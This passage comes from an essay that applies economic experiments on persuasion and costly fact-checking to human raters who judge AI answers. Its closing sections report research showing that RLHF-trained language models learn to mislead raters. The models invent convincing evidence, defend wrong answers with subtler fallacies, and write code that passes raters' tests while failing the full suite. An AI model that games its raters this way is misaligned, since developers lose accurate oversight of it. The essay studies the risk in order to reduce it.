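In a second experiment from Utah State, *Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026), senders buy accuracy, as a newspaper does by hiring reporters, instead of choosing whether to lie. The sender picks a probability q between 50% and 100% that its message will be true and pays 10(2q − 1)² dollars. The receiver sees q and the message. If she endorses the message, the sender gets $10, and she wins $10 if it is true or loses $10 if it is false. If she declines, neither gets anything from the message.

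In the fact-checking treatment, a filter deletes a quarter of false messages before the receiver sees them, and the sender has to pay for a replacement. A message that gets through is therefore more reliable than its stated accuracy. If receivers insist on 70% reliability, the sender can cut the stated accuracy to 64% under the paper's formula. The sender responds to checking in a similar way in Min and Ederer's model, but by lying more instead of spending less.

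The 201 students each played 20 rounds, switching between the two roles. In two further treatments, the receiver faced two senders and could endorse at most one.

| Treatment | Students | Average accuracy chosen | Endorsed messages that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sender | 52 | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| One sender, filter | 50 | 75.4% | 18.5% |
| Two senders | 51 | 81.1% | 17.6% |
| Two senders, filter | 48 | 78.7% | 15.7% |

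Senders did not cut their accuracy when the filter was there. The small difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The receivers' behaviour partly explains this. Under the theory, they should have accepted lower stated accuracy from messages that had passed the filter, but the filter didn't change their endorsement rate by a statistically significant amount at any level of accuracy. A sender that cut its accuracy to 64% would have been relying on an inference that receivers weren't making. So the students may have ignored the theory's advice and still chosen sensibly.

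The filter removed some false messages regardless. At an average accuracy of 75.4%, it alone would reduce the share of false messages from 24.6% to 19.7%, which accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows. Rentschler and Samad call the filter effective at reducing misinformation when they report this result, but in their discussion they describe fact-checking as having no significant effect.

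Receivers' guesses in the urn game followed the correct posterior fairly well, but Samad and Rentschler pooled all four detection rates to show this. A receiver who reacted to flags and to the sender's stated probabilities, but ignored how often the detector misses a lie, could produce much the same pattern.

Receivers were also harder to persuade than the basic model assumes. With equal gains and losses, a receiver who cares only about average earnings endorses anything that is more likely true than false. Without the filter, the students endorsed 12% of messages at an accuracy of 50%, 44% at 60%, and 90% at 70%. Rentschler and Samad attribute this reluctance to risk aversion. In the example where 30% of answers are correct, raising the approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the highest approval rate the sender can achieve from 60% to 43%.

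Senders seem to have understood this part of the game. At those endorsement rates, a sender earned about $4.00 on average by choosing 60% accuracy and $7.40 by choosing 70%. At 85%, every receiver endorsed the message, but the sender kept only $5.10 after paying for accuracy.

Adding a second sender raised accuracy more than the filter did, as the theory predicts. Only one sender can win the endorsement, so each has reason to pay for more accuracy than the other. With two senders, adding the filter seems to have lowered accuracy, also as predicted, though the paper reports the p-value for this difference as 0.012 in one place and 0.189 in another.

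The experiment uses one filter, set at 25%, and the receiver neither pays for it nor decides when to use it. It also leaves out reputation, since partners change every round. Rentschler and Samad expect that fact-checking would improve accuracy if senders had reputations to protect.

### Senders who overlook their own commitment

In both experiments, the receiver saw the sender's rule before she acted. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) studies whether people understand what such a rule does for them. Its games vary in whether the sender can commit to a rule and whether the sender can prove its claims.

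Commitment should make the sender reveal more if it can't prove anything, and less if it can prove whether an answer is correct. For example, if the sender whose answers are 30% correct can't prove anything, the receiver learns nothing without commitment, and with commitment she learns what the 60% policy tells her. If it can prove whether an answer is correct, then without commitment she treats silence as an admission that the answer is wrong, and the sender ends up revealing everything. With commitment, it can promise to stay silent about the 30 correct answers in every 100 and 30 of the wrong ones, and prove only that the other 40 are wrong. She approves all 60 answers it stays silent about.

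The participants' behaviour moved in both predicted directions. Min and Ederer take this as general support for the persuasion model. But Fréchette and colleagues also find what they call commitment blindness, in which some senders behave as if their rule did not bind them. These senders reveal too much when they can prove their claims and too little when they can't.

A sender that reveals too much helps the receiver at its own expense. If it reveals too little, the receiver stops believing the label "correct", which hurts the sender but not necessarily the receiver, since the 60% policy in the basic example was worth nothing to her. A sender that doesn't take commitment into account would also be a poor match for Min and Ederer's model, where the sender offsets a weak detector by choosing exactly how often to lie.

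### Attention that follows the other side's incentives

The models of limited attention assume that a receiver reads more carefully when she has more reason to distrust what she sees. Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, cites a buyer–seller experiment by Almog and Martin as evidence that people can do this.

In that game, played by 238 people in Hamburg, a product is worth 100 or 50 points to the buyer with equal probability. The good product always costs 50. The seller of the bad one can charge 25, or charge 50 to make it look good. The buyer sees the price, but to learn the value she has to add up 20 numbers within two minutes. In half of the design, a seller whose offer is rejected gets nothing. In the other half, the seller gets 20 points, which makes charging 50 for the bad product less risky. The buyer's payoffs are the same in both.

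Sellers bluffed more often when rejection hurt them less. Buyers expected this and made fewer mistakes, accepting fewer bad products at the high price and rejecting fewer good ones. So buyers were more attentive when sellers were less trustworthy, and their attention can limit sellers only if it responds this way. Buyers also rejected too many offers, perhaps because they resented a price that looked unfair. This hurt both sides, and buyers would have earned more points, on average, by accepting the offers they rejected.

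In the experiment, buyers wrongly rejected fewer good products when they were more suspicious, which is hard to reconcile with the entropy model. Under an entropy cost, the posteriors at which a buyer stops looking do not depend on her prior. A more suspicious buyer should therefore reach the "reject" posterior more often, including when the product is good.

Matysková and Montes's proof that the receiver never needs to check relies on a class of costs with this same property. The result doesn't refute their theorem, but it suggests that the cost assumption may fail when people face an opponent. Dean and Neligh studied people working alone and found that their stopping points were largely stable, although accuracy rose more slowly with rewards than entropy-based costs would imply.

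Spurlino's own experiment required one more step of reasoning, which most participants did not take. Two players each decide whether to accept a deal that gives 90 points to one of them and 10 to the other. If either refuses, each gets 30. To find out whom the deal favours, a player has to judge whether a grid contains more red or more blue dots. Some grids have 100 dots and a clear majority, while others have 225 dots and a slimmer majority. Participants recruited online played 120 rounds, and Spurlino varied the difficulty of each player's grid separately.

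A player whose opponent has an easy grid ought to be wary, because the opponent will mostly accept deals that are bad for the player. The vast majority of participants did not react to the opponent's grid. In a follow-up, participants did react when they played against a computer that copied the average behaviour of earlier players and showed them its strategy. So they could use information about what an opponent knew, but had trouble predicting how much an opponent would find out.

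A sender limited by the threat of a check has to make that same prediction. In the earlier example with a fee of 0.4, both sides would do worse if the sender overlooked the option to check and kept to the 60% policy. The sender would get 30% approval instead of 50%, and the receiver would keep 0.76 after fees instead of 0.80.

Spurlino's players sent no messages and did not learn their results until the end, so the comparison is loose. A sender that sees its approvals fall might find the better policy by trial and error, without working out why it is better.

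Spurlino describes an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) in which senders chose how complex to make their disclosures. Senders made them more complex than theory predicts and benefited from it, probably because receivers didn't consider why anyone would choose to be hard to understand.

### Buying more checks than they are worth

The no-checking theorem holds only if the receiver stops looking once the sender's evidence is good enough. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) tested how free evidence affects people's purchases of further evidence. The participants were 72 students, mostly from a university in Guatemala, and 84 in the United States.

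A participant guesses whether a jar is red or blue, each equally likely. The jar holds 100 balls, 60 of them in the jar's colour. She sees four randomly drawn balls for free and may buy up to five more, at a random price between 0 and 100 per ball. She earns 1,000 for a right guess and 300 for a wrong one. She sees either all four free balls before deciding how many to buy, two before and two after, or all four after.

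Suppose she has seen three red balls and one blue, and no more free ones are coming. Her posterior for red is 9/13, or 0.69. One or two extra balls can't change her guess, so she should buy several or none. If she has instead seen two red balls and knows that two more free ones are coming, her posterior is the same, but a single purchased ball could change her guess. The promise of free balls should therefore make her more willing to buy. If the balls seen so far are evenly split, one more ball is useful even without the promise, and the promise should make her less willing to buy.

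Aycinena and colleagues find both effects. At a posterior of 0.69, people bought something in 53.5% of decisions when two more free balls were coming, compared with 34.5% when none were. The gap was smaller, 40.8% compared with 31.3%, when the same people faced both situations. The extra purchases did not make their guesses more accurate, which also fits the theory.

How often people bought is a bigger problem for the theorem. Given the odds in the experiment, a participant with a posterior of 0.69 and no free balls to come should buy only if the price is below about 6, which happens 6% of the time. With two free balls to come, the limit is about 15. Participants bought roughly five times as often as they should have in the first case and about three times as often in the second.

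The sender's evidence in Matysková and Montes's model works like the free balls that participants saw in advance. It has to be just good enough that the receiver doesn't look further, but these participants looked further anyway. At a fee of 0.25, for example, the sender's best policy labels 40 of every 100 answers "correct", and ten of those 40 are wrong. If a third of receivers checked that label anyway, approvals would fall from 40% to 36.7%. Those receivers would break even, because a check is worth exactly its fee at a posterior of 0.75. At any higher posterior, they would lose money by checking. The experiment had no sender, so it did not test whether a sender would respond by making its label more reliable.

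People check less when they have to give up more to do it. Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017) had participants bid in an auction for an item that was also for sale at a posted price, and varied how much they gave up by looking up that price. When participants had to give up more, fewer looked and more overbid, as the model predicted. Nobody in this experiment was trying to persuade the bidders, so it shows only how the receiver responds.

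None of these experiments varies the price of a check while letting the sender change its evidence. Samad and Rentschler's senders can adapt, but their detector is free and works automatically. The two central predictions about cheaper checking therefore remain untested: that it makes a committed sender more honest when evidence is free, and that it can make the sender less informative when evidence is expensive.

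The urn game could test the first of them with one small change, which is to let the receiver pay a fee to see the ball before she guesses. If a right guess earns her $2 and the fee is $1 or more, a committed sender should call half of the blue balls "red". That share should fall to a third at a fee of 80 cents and to a sixth at 50 cents, and no receiver should ever pay. Charging the sender for more informative rules would then test Lukyanov and Safaryan's prediction that a lower fee can lead the sender to reveal less.

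## Human raters who approve AI answers

When a rater judges an AI's answer, the fee for an independent check is the time the check takes. Her stake is how much a wrong verdict harms her, which may be far less than it harms the developer. The state is still whether the answer is correct, and the evidence is anything the AI supplies with it, such as an explanation, a quotation or a link.

A rater can catch a false claim by opening the link the AI cites, because the AI did not write that page. But the AI chose the page, and a rater who follows only its links won't see pages that contradict its answer.

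### What a check costs and what a mistake costs

Suppose that 30% of the answers are correct and that a four-minute check always reveals the truth. If the rater's time is worth $30 an hour and a wrong verdict costs her $10, the check costs $2, so the fee is 0.2 of her stake. By the earlier limit for a perfect check, she approves without checking once 80% of the answers with the same evidence are correct. The AI can then get at most 7.5% of all answers wrongly approved.

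| Length of check | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost of a wrong verdict | Fee relative to stake | Wrongly approved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | $2 | $10 | 0.2 | 7.5% |
| 2 minutes | $1 | $10 | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 4 minutes | $2 | $20 | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 4 minutes | $2 | $4 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 2 minutes | $1 | $4 | 0.25 | 10% |

Only the ratio of the fee to the stake matters, so raising the stake has the same effect as lowering the fee. At a stake of $4, a four-minute check limits the AI no more than having no check. The percentages are upper limits that assume the AI optimizes fully against a rater who knows how reliable its evidence is. A rater who overestimates that reliability can approve more wrong answers than these percentages.

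The wage in the example is realistic. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the "super raters" who worked on Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour at first, and later hires earned $18 to $22. Four minutes is about right for a difficult claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters judge the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. The raters took about 2.4 minutes per sentence overall, and about four minutes in later rounds limited to sentences an AI fact-checker was less sure about.

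But those raters were right only 75% of the time across all the sentences. If a four-minute check is that accurate, a rater with $10 at stake will approve without checking at a posterior of 0.55, because the check would no longer improve her odds enough to be worth the time. The limit on wrong approvals then rises from 7.5% to 24.5%. Making the check 80% accurate would lower the limit to 20%, and halving the time instead would lower it to 16%.

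A rater on an hourly wage loses no pay by checking, but a deadline limits how much she can check. Such a rater has a fixed time budget for checking rather than a fee for each check. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report about a GlobalLogic rater whose time per task shrank from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. At 2.4 minutes per sentence, she could check six of the 25 or so sentences. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports limits as short as three minutes for some tasks on Bard, Google's earlier chatbot.

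The gap between the rater's stake and the developer's can be expensive for the developer. Suppose a wrong approval costs the developer $100, but a wrong verdict costs the rater only $4. She may approve 60 of 100 answers without checking them. If half of those 60 are wrong, the developer loses $3,000, whereas checking them would have cost $120. The developer could raise her stake by rechecking some of her verdicts. If it rechecks one in ten and each mistake it finds costs her $100 in lost bonuses, a wrong verdict costs her $10 on average.

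### How often people check

Outside paid rating work, people rarely open the sources an AI offers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults. PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users* reports that when Google showed these adults an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on only 1% of visits. Many of them probably had little at stake.

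People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may still check few of its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references and clicked on even fewer. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. The students were still satisfied with most of the answers. The sample is tiny, and the researchers told the students nothing about using the references.

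In a larger experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 for none. Only 1% of the visits to such websites were to links the chatbot had supplied.

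A right answer earned participants 10 pence, the equivalent of 29 seconds of their pay, so many of them checked more than the money alone would justify. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. People were more likely to consult other websites if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no clear difference.

Habitual checks, like the automatic ones in Yang's model, don't lead a sender to give more honest evidence. If half of raters always check and never make a mistake, while the other half never check, the AI's best choice is still the 60% policy, and the raters who don't check still approve 30 wrong answers in every 100.

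Some people say the stakes influence whether they verify an AI's output. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants reported always verifying it, 51% reported doing so selectively and 11% never. A quarter said they decided based on the likely consequences of an error. The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people cared most about accuracy on medical or legal questions but did not verify answers consistently.

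Links can influence people who don't open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment with a sample representative of the US population, found that links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that citations chosen at random also raised trust. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

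### Quotations, explanations and critiques

If people weigh the effort of checking against its value, they should miss fewer errors when errors are easier to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, whose error rate was usually one in five. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

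In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was highlighted on the maze. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following it took too much effort. In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference, since people could easily solve those themselves. When the path also changed colour after crossing a wall, participants accepted no wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version.

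Raising the bonus for a right answer from one cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. At the basic pay of $12 an hour, a one-in-five chance of losing 50 cents justifies about 30 seconds of checking, while the same chance of losing one cent justifies less than a second. The experiment therefore supports both parts of the ratio, the fee and the stake.

More recent studies use real AI output, and they show that people can reach a verdict faster without checking becoming easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Of these details, 30% were wrong. One group could open the whole article, one saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and one saw another AI's explanation. The last column of the table is calculated from the group averages.

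| Material shown | Seconds per verdict | Right verdicts | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The explanation nearly halved the time per verdict, but people who relied on it missed more than half of the errors and were as confident as the other groups. Most of this effect does not show up in overall accuracy, because most answers were correct and people were right to accept them. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, the group with the whole article did clearly better than the group with the explanation.

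The passages came straight from the article, so they made it easier to check the answer independently. The explanation came from the second AI, which Irons and colleagues had instructed to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against the answer anyway. Participants believed this AI would check the answer, but they were reading a message from an advocate and had no article to compare it with. An AI told to look for errors might have helped them more.

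Jain and colleagues also find that quotations help raters more than an AI's opinion does. They took the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about and varied which parts of its output raters saw. Search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 69% to 73%. Raters who saw these without the AI's verdict were more accurate than unaided raters when that verdict was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right up to 86% of the time if the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters if it was wrong.

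In a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made the raters less accurate. Practice had already raised their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75% to 83%.

The AI fact-checker can also help by choosing which sentences people should check. Jain and colleagues used its verdict on the sentences it was most confident about and sent the other 15% to people. With several raters per sentence and quotations to help them, this method judged 91.3% of all sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. It works well when people can check only a few sentences, as long as the errors are among those the fact-checker is unsure about. An AI trained to get past this system would gain from errors that the fact-checker confidently accepts.

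In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the relevant facts in an AI's answers cut the time people took to judge each one from 62 seconds to 47. People recognized 84% of the correct answers instead of 79%, but caught fewer of the wrong ones. The highlights made answers look better supported whether or not they were right.

Links to the steps of a calculation gave a better result. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested links that let people hover over a figure in a chatbot's answer to see which data it came from and how the chatbot had calculated it. In an experiment with 90 people, participants rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had program code or no explanation. In a second experiment of the same size, where every claim was correct, participants rated the claims as more accurate with the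 links than with no explanation. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, so they do not show how often people would reject a wrong one.

The results for ordinary source links are mixed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), suggests that sources make answers easier to verify, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. It also notes that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, and few record whether they checked it. A fall in reliance could therefore come from more checking or from general distrust.

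AI critiques have a similar problem to explanations, because the rater may defer to the critic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns of this risk. Jain and colleagues tried showing raters one AI argument for each side, which neither helped nor misled them. They also note that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code, did better than individual people, but that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

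### When training can exploit the raters

These experiments used a fixed AI, so they show how raters respond to its evidence but not how that evidence would change if training rewarded the raters' approval. Votes between rival answers give some idea of what such training would reward. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users compare answers from AI systems with web search, irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Training on those votes would reward a system for adding citations whether or not they supported its claims.

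Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, were harder to impress and preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that people preferred fewer but more varied citations, and penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening a source, so an AI could avoid the penalty and still cite pages that don't support its claims.

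*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of adaptation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's judgments, then trains the AI to score well on that model. Wen and colleagues compared AI systems before and after this training. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and did not know which version had produced it.

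| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approvals | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The comparison of wrong answers uses only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Wen and colleagues also trained versions on correctness itself. These gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

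Raters made more mistakes judging the trained model's answers, even though they did not check them less. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, though a right verdict earned them only $1.50 more than a wrong one, equal to three minutes' pay at $30 an hour. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained version, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

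Training had changed how much a given check revealed. The reward for programs came from the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly write a few simple tests. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests that raters wrote. In one case, the trained version's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original version's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

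The trained version's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests. On the questions, the original version sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, while the trained version invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and subtler fallacies. The fee limit assumes a fixed cost and accuracy for each check, but here training made checks harder and less accurate. Halving the time a test suite takes to run therefore won't halve wrong approvals if training teaches the AI which errors the suite misses.

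Wen and colleagues did not vary how hard answers were to check during training, so their experiment doesn't show whether easier checks would have made the AI more honest. To find out, one could train one copy of the AI on verdicts from raters who had three minutes to check and another on verdicts from raters who had 15, then have a separate group of raters judge both. If the fee limit is a good guide, the second copy should give convincing evidence for wrong answers less often.

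Lukyanov and Safaryan's sender withdraws evidence to save money when checks become cheaper. An AI in training is unlikely to do the same when checks become easier, because it can add another paragraph of explanation with very little effort. That could change if developers penalize long answers or limit the number of searches.

Like Min and Ederer's sender, an AI rewarded only for approval loses nothing by trying to get a wrong answer approved. Developers can change this by penalizing exposed errors or by rewarding correctness where they can measure it.

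An AI may also be unable to tell which of its answers are correct, whereas the sender in the fee example can sort them perfectly. Suppose the most reliable group of answers the AI can pick out is 70% correct. A rater with a perfect check, a $2 fee and $10 at stake needs at least 80% to be correct before she will approve without checking, so she never does, and no wrong answer gets through. As the AI gets better at recognizing its mistakes, it comes closer to the 7.5% limit.

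Training can also push the AI past that limit, because it rewards each answer separately. A committed sender doesn't try to get every wrong answer approved, because raters would stop believing its evidence. In training, convincing evidence for one more wrong answer raises the reward for that answer. It lowers the rewards for all the others only if raters notice that the evidence has become less reliable. If developers don't update the reward model, it keeps rewarding the evidence as before. Wrong approvals can then rise well above 7.5% until raters learn to distrust the evidence and developers train on their new verdicts.
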